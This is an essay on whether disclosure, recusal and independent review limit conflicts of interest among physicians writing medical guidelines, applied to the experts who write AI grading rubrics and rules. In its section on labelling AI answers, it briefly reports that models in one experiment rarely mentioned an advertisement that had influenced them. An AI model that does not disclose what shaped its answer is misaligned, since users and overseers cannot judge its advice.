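The findings carry over best to physicians who write grading rubrics. Like the panel members, they are physicians who deal with the same companies and judge what counts as a good answer. If the 262 physicians behind OpenAI's HealthBench had industry ties at the same rate as American physicians, about 150 would have received something from industry over ten years. The true number could be quite different because they had practised in many countries. A payment also matters only if the payer has a stake in the criterion the physician is writing.

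These results are harder to apply to a developer's own staff. Nejstgaard's team excluded industries other than drugs and devices, as well as ties that people have only through their institution, because the effects might differ. An employee who drafts a behaviour specification is paid by one company and often owns shares in it. That resembles the exclusive ties that were associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's study, but her committee members were outsiders judging someone else's product at a recorded meeting, whereas an employee writes rules for the employer's own product and is expected to consider the employer's interests. Employment probably biases people in the same direction, and could well do so more strongly, but the medical studies didn't measure its effect.

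The direction of bias is also less obvious for an AI developer than for a drug company, which wants its drug recommended. A developer might gain from a vague answer that avoids a lawsuit, or from a chatty one that keeps people using the product, and counting favourable recommendations would detect neither. For answers about food, at least some evidence concerns the food industry itself. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite a review in which industry-funded nutrition studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.72. This ratio is close to the one for drug guidelines.

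Guideline panels also work under constraints that AI developers have mostly not adopted for their content policies, such as a systematic review for each question, a stated rating of the evidence and a formal vote. Nejstgaard's team suggests that conflicts of interest may affect opinion pieces more because their writers have more freedom in interpreting the evidence, but the confidence interval for opinion pieces is too wide to prove a larger effect. If this explanation is right, a rule that three employees settle in a shared document would be closer to an opinion piece than to a guideline in its exposure to conflicts of interest.

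A bias of the size seen in guidelines would be hard to detect from the rules alone. If industry's preferred side had a 63% chance of winning each of ten evenly split questions, it would win nine or more only about 7% of the time, compared with 1% under an unbiased process.

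## Does disclosing a conflict of interest reduce the harm it does?

If readers can't detect a bias of that size in the rules, the obvious remedy is to tell them who wrote the rules and who pays the writers. Journals, guideline bodies and governments rely on disclosure, partly because it is cheap and lets the writers keep their fees.

Suppose a developer announces that it will publish the industry payments of every physician who writes its grading rubrics. A cardiologist might turn down a consulting fee from a statin maker to stay off the list (deterrence). If she takes the fee, she might write her criteria more carefully because the payment will be public (restraint). Readers who see the list might trust the assistant's answers on statins less (warning). Researchers have tested all three effects, and the results differed widely.

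### Do experts declare their ties?

Danish doctors need permission from the national medicines authority before they work for a drug company, and the authority publishes their names. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* compared that register with 45 guidelines. The register listed ties for 135 of the 254 authors, but only one guideline included a statement of interests. That statement covered three of its four authors, all of whom had ties. The other 132 authors with ties had reported them to the state, but the guidelines did not disclose them. Many may never have been asked to declare their ties, since none of the medical societies' manuals for guideline authors included a policy on conflicts of interest.

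In *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (2016), Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues examined Canadian guidelines that recommended particular drugs. They excluded 40 that contained neither disclosures nor contact details for an author. In the 28 they could study, 48 people had worked on more than one guideline, and 20 of them had declared different interests in different guidelines. Some had probably formed new ties in between, or answered differently worded questions. In one guideline, all 19 disclosure statements were too vague to show whether the authors had ties to the makers of the drugs they recommended.

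A firm rule can increase disclosure quickly. Shnier and colleagues report that Germany's association of medical societies introduced new disclosure rules in 2010, and that the share of guidelines with disclosures rose from 8% to 95% in 2011. But disclosures can be incomplete. When researchers compared what American medical authors had declared with what companies reported paying them, the two records differed 69% of the time. Authors who left out a tie favoured the companies' products in 73% of cases, compared with 62% for authors without ties. The figure for all authors with ties, declared or not, was 74%, so there is no sign that authors who declared their ties wrote more cautiously.

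Prominent researchers also fail to disclose payments. MedCity News reports that José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, resigned after journalists found that he had left company payments out of his journal articles. The payments included more than $3 million from the drug maker Roche.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, ran the best-known experiment on what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full figures. They made each of 147 students an adviser or an estimator. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. They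 did this for six jars.

Estimators earned up to $5 a jar for an accurate guess. In the first of three groups, advisers were paid in the same way. In the other two, advisers earned up to $5.50, with more pay the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about this incentive. In the other, they saw a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion, explaining that the adviser's pay depended on how high their guess was. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

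| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

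Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated about twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seem to have taken some notice of the warning, since their guesses were $3.35 below the advice when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below it when it was disclosed. But disclosure also raised the advice by $4.00, so the estimators corrected for only about two thirds of the increase. The extra exaggeration and the larger errors were statistically significant, while the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

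With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice happened to move them towards the truth. But individual guesses were further off than without disclosure, because some estimators discounted the advice too much and others too little.

Cain and his colleagues addressed this problem in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000. This time, discounting the advice brought estimators closer to the right answer. They still earned less with disclosure than without it, according to Loewenstein,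 Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*.

The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they hear. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and found better support for moral licensing. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed because some advisers toned down their advice, expecting people to ignore an obvious overstatement.

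Estimators had a different difficulty, because a number stays in people's minds even when they know they should ignore it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students received suggested answers to factual questions, such as a US population of 422 million or 141 million when the true figure was 281 million. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low. Their answers still followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

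The coin-jar researchers did not claim that disclosure always helps advisers and hurts the people they advise. Their paper calls the experiment "admittedly stylized", as quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. The participants were students who spent an hour guessing the value of coins, with no patients or professional reputation at stake.

### Following advice that people distrust

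Disclosure can also make people more likely to take bad advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers in Pittsburgh and had one advise the other on which of two dice lotteries to play. Nearly everyone preferred the prizes in lottery A, but advisers with a conflict could win something only if their partner chose B. When these advisers recommended B, 53% of partners who didn't know about the conflict followed the advice. Among partners whose adviser had disclosed it, 81% did, even though they trusted the advice less. When the researchers raised the value of the prizes, 36% followed the advice without disclosure and 82% with it.

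People said they felt uncomfortable refusing and wanted to help the adviser. Once both knew what the adviser stood to gain, turning down the advice meant denying a stranger a prize, and it could also look like an accusation. The pressure was lower when the researchers disclosed the conflict, with 52% following the bad advice, compared with 84% when the adviser disclosed it. Privacy also helped. In one experiment, 88% chose B in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, but only 50% stuck with it after the adviser left. Even among people who made their only decision in private, though, 59% followed the bad advice with disclosure, compared with 15% without.

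In another setting, disclosure increased trust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study of more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. Surgeons who admit this bias may differ in other ways, so the researchers also showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the surgeon. Of the men who heard the admission, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men took the admission as a sign of expertise. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports a similar effect with bloggers. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

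The social pressure should mostly disappear when someone reads an AI answer alone, because no adviser is present to offend. The expertise effect is more of a concern, because a note that the specialists behind an answer "also advise leading drug companies" could easily read as a credential, particularly to someone skimming.

### Students and professionals

In a later series of studies, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that practising doctors and financial advisers typically gave less biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict. When people were only playing the part of an adviser, disclosure tended to make them more biased in financial settings and less biased in medical ones. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds advisers of what their profession expects. Doctors and real financial advisers believe they should put their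 patients or clients first, whereas a student pretending to be a financial adviser may assume that the job is to make money.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt this interpretation. They point out that in some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so anyone who recommended the other was knowingly giving bad advice. The financial advisers didn't know for certain which option was better, so they could tell themselves that their advice was reasonable. The medical setting may therefore have produced better advice only because advisers there couldn't excuse bad advice in this way. Cain and Banker accept that disclosure reduced deliberate lying under medical norms when Sah removed this excuse from both settings, but not that it reduces unintentional bias, which is the more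 common problem in medicine.

They raise the same objection to two other experiments, in which disclosure combined with feedback or penalties had good results. Participants in those experiments could see that an adviser had given a value outside the possible range, but patients seldom get such proof. Cain helped design the coin-jar experiment, so he has a stake in this dispute, but the argument is good.

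The two sets of results are compatible if disclosure mainly restrains people from doing what they already recognise as wrong. It would then stop a doctor from recommending a drug she knows to be worse, but do little to restrain one who has come to believe, after years of pleasant contact with a company, that its drug is slightly better. Most disputed health questions are like the second case. A physician deciding whether a rubric should award 5 points or 8 for mentioning alcohol's cancer risk can defend either number, so she could justify the lower one even if a brewer had paid her.

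Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a version of the coin-jar game in which advisers had to think about their reputations with clients. This concern curbed self-serving advice, but only when conflicts of interest were not disclosed.

### Turning down the money

In all the coin-jar studies, the experimenters imposed the conflict of interest, but doctors can usually refuse a company's fee. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what difference that choice makes. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised could see only a small corner of it. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. On average, it was 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

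The researchers then let advisers choose between two pay schemes, one that rewarded an accurate estimate and one that paid twice as much for a large overestimate. The share who took the second, conflicted scheme fell from 63% without disclosure to 33% when they had to reveal their choice. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with university alumni, compulsory disclosure cut acceptance of the conflicted scheme from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure cut it to 23% when the other person would learn if the adviser had kept quiet. Many of those who refused the conflicted scheme gave ethical reasons.

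These advisers gave up a few dollars, which is much easier than giving up fees like those paid to Japan's rheumatoid arthritis panel. Public payment registers are a better test of disclosure. The largest is Open Payments in the United States, which Congress created in 2010. Drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors, including meals worth as little as about $10, and the government publishes them.

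The register seems to have reduced payments only slightly. The marketing researchers Guo, Sriram and Manchanda followed payments for 16 diabetes drugs to about 50,000 physicians, comparing states where payments became public at different times. They estimated that disclosure lowered monthly payments by 2% on average. The effect was smaller for the doctors companies already paid most, and some payments rose. Deck and Tracy also mention evidence that payments increased for physicians who accepted more than $100. Most American physicians still received at least one payment in the decade after companies began reporting.

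The effect of Open Payments on prescribing is harder to measure because the program began almost simultaneously across the country. An earlier Massachusetts law allows a better comparison. Guo's team compared doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the state line, and found that prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics fell after the law took effect in 2009. But the law also restricted gifts and meals, so disclosure may not explain all of the decline.

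Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure works in other fields, it is usually more because those who must disclose change their behaviour than because of what readers do. In BETA's *When conflict of interest disclosures backfire*, an Australian government podcast, Sah gives the example of restaurants in Los Angeles, which improved their hygiene after the city introduced public grades. Customers benefited without needing to understand food safety. But a restaurant with a bad grade loses customers, whereas a doctor with a long entry in Open Payments seems to lose very little.

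### What patients do with the information

Few patients look up their doctor's industry payments, and Sah mentions a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists such payments. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. The trial included just over 1,900 patients whose doctors had financial relationships with industry worth $20,000 or more. Some received a letter before their appointment that disclosed their doctor's relationship and explained the risks and benefits of these relationships, so they did not have to search for the information. The others received the usual appointment letter.

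Following lessons from laboratory studies, the hospital sent the letter instead of the doctor, and patients could read it at home. The letter did inform people, since 57% of recipients knew about their doctor's tie when the researchers asked them afterwards. But recipients trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as the other patients did, and they missed or cancelled about as many appointments. Of the patients who remembered the letter, 6% said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

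Sah suspects that patients were protecting a relationship they depended on, since it is hard to look for another doctor when you are ill. Some may also have sensibly judged their doctor more by years of good care than by a consulting contract. The trial found that a clear, well-timed letter had almost no visible effect on trust or attendance, even though most recipients noticed it. It didn't measure whether patients questioned their prescriptions more.

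The wording of a disclosure may also matter. *Clinician conflicts of interest at the Cleveland Clinic*, a commentary, criticises the hospital's public web page about its doctors' ties to industry. The page describes these ties in very positive terms, never uses the phrase "conflicts of interest" and does not mention the risk of inappropriate prescribing. A reader could conclude that the doctors with the most industry money were the best ones.

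### A label on the answer, or a list of interests

Deterrence is the best supported of the three effects, though most of the evidence comes from the laboratory and the effect in American medicine was small. Deterrence works only if people can refuse the tie and know beforehand that it will become public. Whether disclosure restrains someone who already has a conflict depends on the profession and on how obvious bad advice would be. The evidence that a warning lets readers protect themselves is poor.

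A label on an AI answer relies almost entirely on warning the reader. Suppose a reply about statins carries a note that two of the physicians who wrote the relevant rubric had taken money from a statin maker. The reader doesn't know what those physicians would have written without the money, so can't tell whether to ignore the answer, halve the claimed benefit or change nothing. The developer also couldn't rely on the model to disclose what influenced it, because the models in Omar's experiment rarely mentioned the advertisement that had influenced them.

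Showing a second, independent answer beside the first might help more. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they could compare it with unconflicted advice. This worked only if people saw both pieces of advice together, each carried an accurate disclosure, and the conflicted one was clearly biased. An assistant could easily show both answers together, but the comparison would fail when the bias is subtle, which is when readers most need help.

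A published list of interests may work better if the developer uses it to influence who writes the rules, and not only to inform users. The developer would have to tell physicians before recruiting them that it will publish their names, the companies that pay them, the amounts and the topics they worked on. Some would then decline either the company's money or the rubric work, which would remove the conflict. In the United States, outsiders could check the entries against Open Payments, which matters because authors' own declarations are often incomplete. The list should also explicitly label conflicts of interest as conflicts.

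No such list can deter a conflict that the developer can't or won't give up. Employees will still own shares, and the company will still need revenue. For those interests, the situation resembles the original coin-jar experiment, where advisers could not refuse the conflict and some apparently felt freer once they had admitted it. OpenAI's public log of its advertising rules did not stop it from opening medical conversations to advertisers.

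## Does removing conflicted members from the decision work?

When people can't or won't give up an interest, an organisation can keep them away from the decision. Recusal seems more reliable than disclosure because it doesn't depend on readers noticing a warning. Medical bodies have tried measures ranging from withholding a single vote to replacing a whole committee.

### From losing a vote to leaving the panel

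In the mildest form of removal, a conflicted expert takes part in everything except the vote. *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* describes a panel that worked this way. Members could not vote if they had written a study used as evidence, or had ties to the maker of a relevant product or to one of its competitors. The panel relied on members to declare these conflicts themselves.

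An expert who can't vote can still persuade those who can, so a stricter rule also excludes her from the discussion. Many organisations bar conflicted experts from chairing, because a chair can steer the agenda and decide when to end a discussion. Others limit them to a minority of the panel. *Survivorship care for people affected by advanced or metastatic cancer* reports that most members of its panel had no conflict under the American Society of Clinical Oncology's policy. A minority can still have a lot of power. If four of 12 members have conflicts and vote together, they need only three of the other eight for a majority, while their opponents need seven of those eight.

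Full exclusion keeps conflicted experts off the panel. The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards for American guidelines call for this "whenever possible". If a panel can't do its work without conflicted members, they should be a minority and should not chair it. Under the standards, members should also sell investments in affected companies and leave those companies' advisory boards.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, published nine principles for managing conflicts of interest in 2015. According to the limbic, a medical news site, the network wants developers to make "all possible efforts" to avoid members with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones, but accepts that some panels will include them. In Canada, *Managing conflicts of interest in the development of health guidelines* (Traversy, Barnieh and colleagues, 2021) based its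 advice on the network's approach. It found that some developers allowed no conflicts, while others had no public policy.

The last column of the table comes from *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2016). Campsall, Colizza and colleagues asked medical organisations about their rules, and sixty described them.

| Degree of recusal | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | Guidelines International Network, 2015 | Organisations with such a rule (of 60) |
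|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | No specific rule | Nobody with a direct financial conflict decides a recommendation | 36 |
| No discussion | No specific rule | May speak if the panel needs the expertise and hears a balance of views | The same 36 |
| No chair | Required | Required, or an unconflicted co-chair leads | 39 |
| Minority only | Required | No fixed share | 41 |
| Full exclusion | Whenever possible | "All possible efforts" | 42 try to recruit unconflicted members |

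### Do organisations follow their own rules?

Campsall's team compared these answers with the guidelines the organisations published in 2012. Of the 41 organisations that required most panel members to have no conflicts, 25 had produced at least one guideline in which most panel members disclosed ties to drug or device companies.

Some of the 25 may not have broken their own rule. The survey took place between December 2013 and April 2014, so an organisation could have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline. The researchers also counted any tie to a drug or device company, whereas an organisation might count only ties relevant to the subject. But about half of all the guidelines in the study did not disclose their members' interests, so any breaches in those would have gone undetected. Only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for dealing with violations, so it is unclear how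 most would have handled a complaint.

Written policies were often weak too. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Conflict of Interest Policies for Organizations*, compared the policies of major guideline producers with seven of the Institute of Medicine's standards. No policy met all seven, and nine organisations met none. Scott and Guyatt, in *Suggestions for improving guideline utility and trustworthiness*, cite a review in which only a third of 130 American specialty guidelines met more than half of the institute's standards. But those guidelines dated from 2006 to 2011, so most of them predated the standards.

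Some evidence links stricter policies to more cautious recommendations. Campsall and colleagues counted how many of 18 procedures for managing conflicts each organisation had. With each additional procedure, guidelines contained 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32% more against them. If the 9% figure held across the range, five more procedures would go with about 38% fewer favourable recommendations of these products (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). Favourable recommendations of drugs and devices in general did not fall, so the difference appeared for patented products, where companies had most to gain.

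This association may exist because organisations with long policies are more careful, or because they write about different drugs. The whole analysis also included only about 30 recommendations against patented products. The study can't show which of the 18 procedures mattered, or whether recusal was one of them.

### Counting the votes again

Lurie and colleagues (2006) tested recusal more directly in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* by recalculating votes on FDA drug committees without the conflicted members. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the agency for more disclosure. They examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004, and at 73% of them at least one voting participant declared a conflict.

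According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA could let a conflicted committee member take part if the interest was unlikely to affect the member's integrity and the agency's need for the person outweighed the conflict. It recused members in only 1% of cases, 22 in all, and the transcripts give a reason for just four. In one of those four cases, the member had invented a competing product. He stayed off the committee that day but spoke in the public part of the same meeting after disclosing his conflict.

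The recalculation covered the meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a drug and had at least one conflicted voter. Without the conflicted votes, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes. It became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four. The majority did not change at any of the meetings. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that FDA supporters praised the study as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policies were working.

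Conflicted members can favour a drug without changing the panel's decision. Suppose that four members of a 12-member panel have conflicts and all vote yes. If the drug wins 9–3, it still passes 5–3 without them. An 8–4 approval becomes a 4–4 tie, which is no longer a majority, and a 7–5 approval becomes a 3–5 rejection. Removing the four therefore changes the result only if the drug won by four votes or fewer. Of the 76 FDA votes that Lurie's team analysed, 34 were unanimous, and removing some of the voters can't reverse a unanimous vote.

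Removing conflicted members would have changed the results of two close votes in February 2005. An FDA committee was considering whether three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, were too dangerous to the heart to be sold. It backed Bextra by 17 votes to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. The *New York Times* found that ten of the voters had ties to the makers, and that nine of the ten had backed each of these two drugs. Without the ten, the committee would have rejected Bextra by 12 to 8 and Vioxx by 14 to 8. Lurie and colleagues mention this meeting but did not include it, because it took place after their study period and the FDA had not classed it as a meeting about a specific product. Despite the committee's votes, the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra two months later, and Vioxx, which Merck had already withdrawn, never returned to the market.

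The FDA's supporters read too much into the study. It shows that removing conflicted members' votes would rarely have changed the result, but not what would have happened if those members had been excluded from the meeting. The recalculation still counts the votes of any colleagues they persuaded during the discussion. If a respected cardiologist with a consulting contract persuaded two colleagues to back a drug, both of their votes still count. The recalculation also leaves the conflicted members' seats empty, whereas an agency that excluded them would appoint replacements, who would ask different questions.

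### Putting methodologists in charge

The American College of Chest Physicians tried a more ambitious approach for the ninth edition of its guideline on preventing and treating blood clots, published in 2012. It rejected 13 of 150 nominees because of excessive financial ties. It then put a methodologist, an expert in research methods who had no conflict of interest on the subject, in charge of each of the 14 chapters containing recommendations. A leading specialist, who might have conflicts, served as deputy editor. Conflicted specialists could help to find, summarise and interpret the evidence but were supposed to stay out of the final discussion and the vote on any recommendation that touched their interests.

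The college treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones. A specialist had an intellectual conflict if she had received a grant for research on the question or published research or commentary on it.

Neumann, then a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, studied the results with several colleagues in two papers from 2013. One colleague, Gordon Guyatt, had helped design the policy. For the first paper, they interviewed eight methodologists and seven leading specialists. Six in each group said panels had applied the limits on discussion loosely. One methodologist admitted to having "kept hammering the recommendations more or less until everybody was happy", while conflicted members were still commenting.

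The ban on voting had little effect, partly because the panels settled nearly everything by consensus. Only nine of the guideline's 628 recommendations went to a vote at the final conference, in February 2011. Members voted anonymously by electronic keypad, after the organisers had repeatedly told them not to vote on questions where they had a conflict.

Most conflicted members voted anyway. Neumann's team surveyed all 67 people who had attended, and compared their answers with the interests they had declared to the college and in more than 1,400 journal articles. On seven questions, between 5% (one of 19) and 33% of the conflicted members abstained. On an eighth, about specialised clinics for patients taking blood thinners, all 14 conflicted members abstained, and on the ninth nobody had a conflict. If all the votes that broke the rule went to the winning side, they could have changed the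 result on two questions. Some members may have forgotten an old tie or not seen how it related to another panel's question. But the rule was impossible to enforce, because the ballot was secret and nobody could see who was voting.

The share of strong recommendations nevertheless fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33% in the new one. Since conflicted members mostly stayed in the discussions and voted, recusal probably didn't cause much of this drop. Neumann's team attributes more of it to the methodologists who led the chapters. The college also applied GRADE more strictly, which tends to lower evidence ratings and so weaken recommendations. The figures come from two editions of one guideline, with no comparison group, and a weaker recommendation isn't always a better one. Even so, everyone the team interviewed, including the specialists who disliked the rest of the policy, thought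 having an unconflicted methodologist was an improvement.

Keeping an expert off one panel doesn't stop him from advising others. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit*, a critical review of guidelines on preventing clots, describes one example. The lead author of the advice on hospital patients in the college's eighth edition had received fees or grants from several makers of blood thinners, and the college restricted his role in the ninth. Three months after the ninth edition appeared, a Canadian patient safety kit partly funded by Pfizer came out with him as first author. The review argues that the kit exaggerated the benefit of one class of blood thinners by counting clots that cause no symptoms, though experts had come to consider most of these clots harmless.

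### Does recusal throw away expertise?

The usual objection to recusal is that the people who know most about a treatment have often worked with its maker. In September 2005, an FDA committee assessed the possible heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee backed the drug. Weeks later, other researchers reported more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it, and its developers soon abandoned it.

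A cardiologist should have been there, though nobody can know whether the missing one would have changed the committee's mind. The FDA could have invited another, since it often brought in outside consultants for single meetings. Lurie's team found that seven of the 16 committees kept the share of participants with conflicts at or below 20%, so committees with few conflicts were possible in at least some fields. They are harder to form where there are few specialists and companies employ most of them. Congress tightened the FDA's conflict rules in 2007 and, as *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* notes, relaxed them in a later law.

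Some of the chest physicians' specialists raised a related complaint. One said that so few members could vote in some chapters that methodologists and ordinary clinicians had a lot of power, while experts with much to contribute "felt so cut off by the policy" that they never fully engaged. In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the specialist fell out, and those involved did not want to work on the next edition. The college thus had some of the drawbacks of recusal even though it had hardly enforced the rule. Neumann and his colleagues suggest that people mind losing a role more than the practical effect justifies.

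The best reply is that a panel can hear evidence from conflicted experts without letting them take part in the decision. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes open forums where manufacturers, professional associations, patients and others present evidence and criticise a draft, after which the panel deliberates in private. A cardiologist with a consulting contract could explain in such a forum why a drug trial measured the wrong outcome, then leave before the panel decides how strongly to recommend the drug.

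Specialist knowledge also comes with preferences. A review of 22 studies, cited by Eccles and colleagues, found that people who perform a procedure tend to approve of more uses for it. In all five of those studies that compared single-profession panels with mixed ones, the mixed panels were more conservative. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed standard existed to show which panels were right.

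The division between witness and judge works less well when the panel has to choose which outcomes to measure or which patients to consider. These choices require detailed clinical knowledge, and they can settle the recommendation before anyone votes. Methodologists aren't neutral about everything either. Several specialists complained that the college's policy counted a paper on a drug as an intellectual conflict but ignored the methodologists' professional investment in GRADE. Neumann and two of his co-authors acknowledged having this investment. Specialists were bitterly divided over the idea of intellectual conflicts, and one called it "just crap".

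### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

Rules about conflicts of interest give power to whoever decides which interests count. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC on who should receive which vaccines. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and had become a rubber stamp for any vaccine. His department gave another reason, unrelated to conflicts, which was that without the dismissals the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the members until 2028.

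Kennedy cited a congressional investigation from 2000, which found that four of the eight committee members who voted on guidelines for a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, had ties to companies developing rival versions. The manufacturer withdrew that vaccine in 1999 after some infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction. This history was a good reason for stricter rules in 2000, but not for dismissing a different set of people 25 years later.

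By then conflicts had become uncommon. In August 2025, Genevieve Kanter and other researchers reported in *JAMA* that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The remaining conflicts were mostly research funding. These figures rely on members' own declarations, so they could be too low, but the fall is large. Kennedy had previously used a figure of 97%, from a 2009 inspector general's report on the CDC's advisers, but that was the share of disclosure forms with at least one omission, such as a missing date, not the share of advisers with conflicts.

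Under the committee's existing recusal rules, members declared their interests at meetings and abstained from votes on the products of companies that funded their research. If Kennedy thought these rules too weak, he could have tightened them or removed the few members with company ties. He instead dismissed every member, including those without conflicts, which let him choose all the replacements.

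Some of the replacements had interests on the other side. Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff had earned fees as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck over its vaccines, and Vicky Pebsworth was on the board of the National Vaccine Information Center, which campaigns against vaccine mandates. These interests don't make them wrong about any vaccine, any more than a research grant from Merck would. But disqualifying people who were paid by a manufacturer while accepting people who were paid to testify against it will select for one opinion.

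The new committee soon began to change the government's advice. In September 2025, it recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). Later it weakened the recommendation on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people and had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be balanced. The ruling relied on that requirement, not on a conflict-of-interest rule. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees, set aside the committee's votes under Kennedy, and stopped a CDC plan to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines.

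The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on October 6, the chief appeals judge said Murphy's order did not explain why blocking them was legally justified. The government's lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might also block any new appointees. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third, planned for late October. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reported that the disruption was continuing, and quoted advice to check other sources before believing what the CDC publishes.

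## Does independent review correct biased recommendations?

Disclosure and recusal apply to the people who write a recommendation, whereas independent review leaves those people in place and has others check their work. Reviewers are strictly independent only if neither the writers nor any interested party chose or pays them, and few reviews in medicine meet that standard.

Reviewers can step in at three stages. Before a panel meets, separate researchers can collect and summarise the evidence, which stops panel members from citing only the trials they like. The members can still disagree about what the evidence is worth, as the Japanese gout panel did. Once the panel has a draft, outsiders can criticise it, or a committee can refuse to approve it. A critic might have noticed that Britain's Intensive Care Society had left out the complications of the procedure it recommended. After publication,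 somebody with enough authority can reopen the decision, but by then doctors are following it and the panel members have reputations to defend.

### The Lyme disease guideline

Ticks spread Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that doctors usually treat with a few weeks of antibiotics. Some patients still have fatigue, pain and poor concentration months later. A minority of doctors believe the infection has survived in these patients, and prescribe antibiotics for much longer. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, the main American society for infection specialists, rejects this view. Its October 2006 guideline found no convincing biological evidence that the infection persists after the recommended treatment, and advised against antibiotics for people whose symptoms had lasted six months or more.

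Johnson and Stricker (2010), in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, report that under the previous edition of the guidelines, insurers had refused to pay for longer treatment and some doctors who provided it had faced charges of unprofessional conduct. In November 2006 Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, opened an antitrust investigation. Antitrust law normally deals with companies that fix prices or shut out rivals, but Lyme patient groups had argued to him that a dominant medical society's guideline works like an industry standard, so the society must write it through a fair and open process. Johnson herself helped develop that argument.

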